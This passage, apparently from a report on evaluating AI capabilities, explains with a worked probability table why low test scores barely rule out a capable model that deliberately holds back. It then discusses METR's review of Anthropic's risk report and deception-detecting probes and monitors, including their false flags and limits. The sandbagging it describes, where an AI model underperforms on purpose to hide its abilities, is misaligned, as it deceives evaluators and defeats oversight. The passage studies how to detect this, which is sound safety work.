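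This kind of reassurance is weakest for the model that people worry about most, a capable one that holds back. Suppose the middle column below shows an evaluator's beliefs before any tests. Suppose also that a model with limited ability and a capable model that holds back each get a low score on a dangerous task 95% of the time, while a capable model that does its best gets a low score 5% of the time.

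| Kind of model | Before the tests | After a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | 60% | 90% |
| High ability, does its best | 35% | 3% |
| High ability, holds back | 5% | 7% |

The low score nearly rules out a capable model that does its best, and makes one that holds back slightly more likely. The chance that the model is highly capable has fallen from 40% to 10%, so the evaluator is right to feel safer overall. But most of the remaining risk comes from a capable model that holds back, and repeating the same test can never catch it. The evaluator needs a different kind of evidence, such as a test after fine-tuning.

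Evaluators can also disagree about abilities that a model does show. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. This time the reviewers had extensive private data and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The two reviews covered different risks, so the difference between them does not show that more access would have changed the first one's conclusions.

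A model's internal activity can also provide evidence of hidden ability, and this evidence does not depend on the model choosing to give a good answer. The probe in Gekhman's study found such evidence for factual knowledge, and researchers have extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero in a similar way. In the sandbagging game, a probe that looked for signs of deception correctly flagged one underperforming model on many of the tests. It also wrongly flagged harmless oddities like the double negatives, and the testers found its readings hard to interpret and check.

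Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult to obtain, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving workable. He wrote that Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A probe that detects deception may miss a model that underperforms for some other reason, such as a prompt that does not suit it. A probe that finds knowledge of a subject does not show how well the model could use that knowledge. Researchers can measure a probe's errors only on models whose hidden abilities they already know about, and so far those are mostly models built for such tests.
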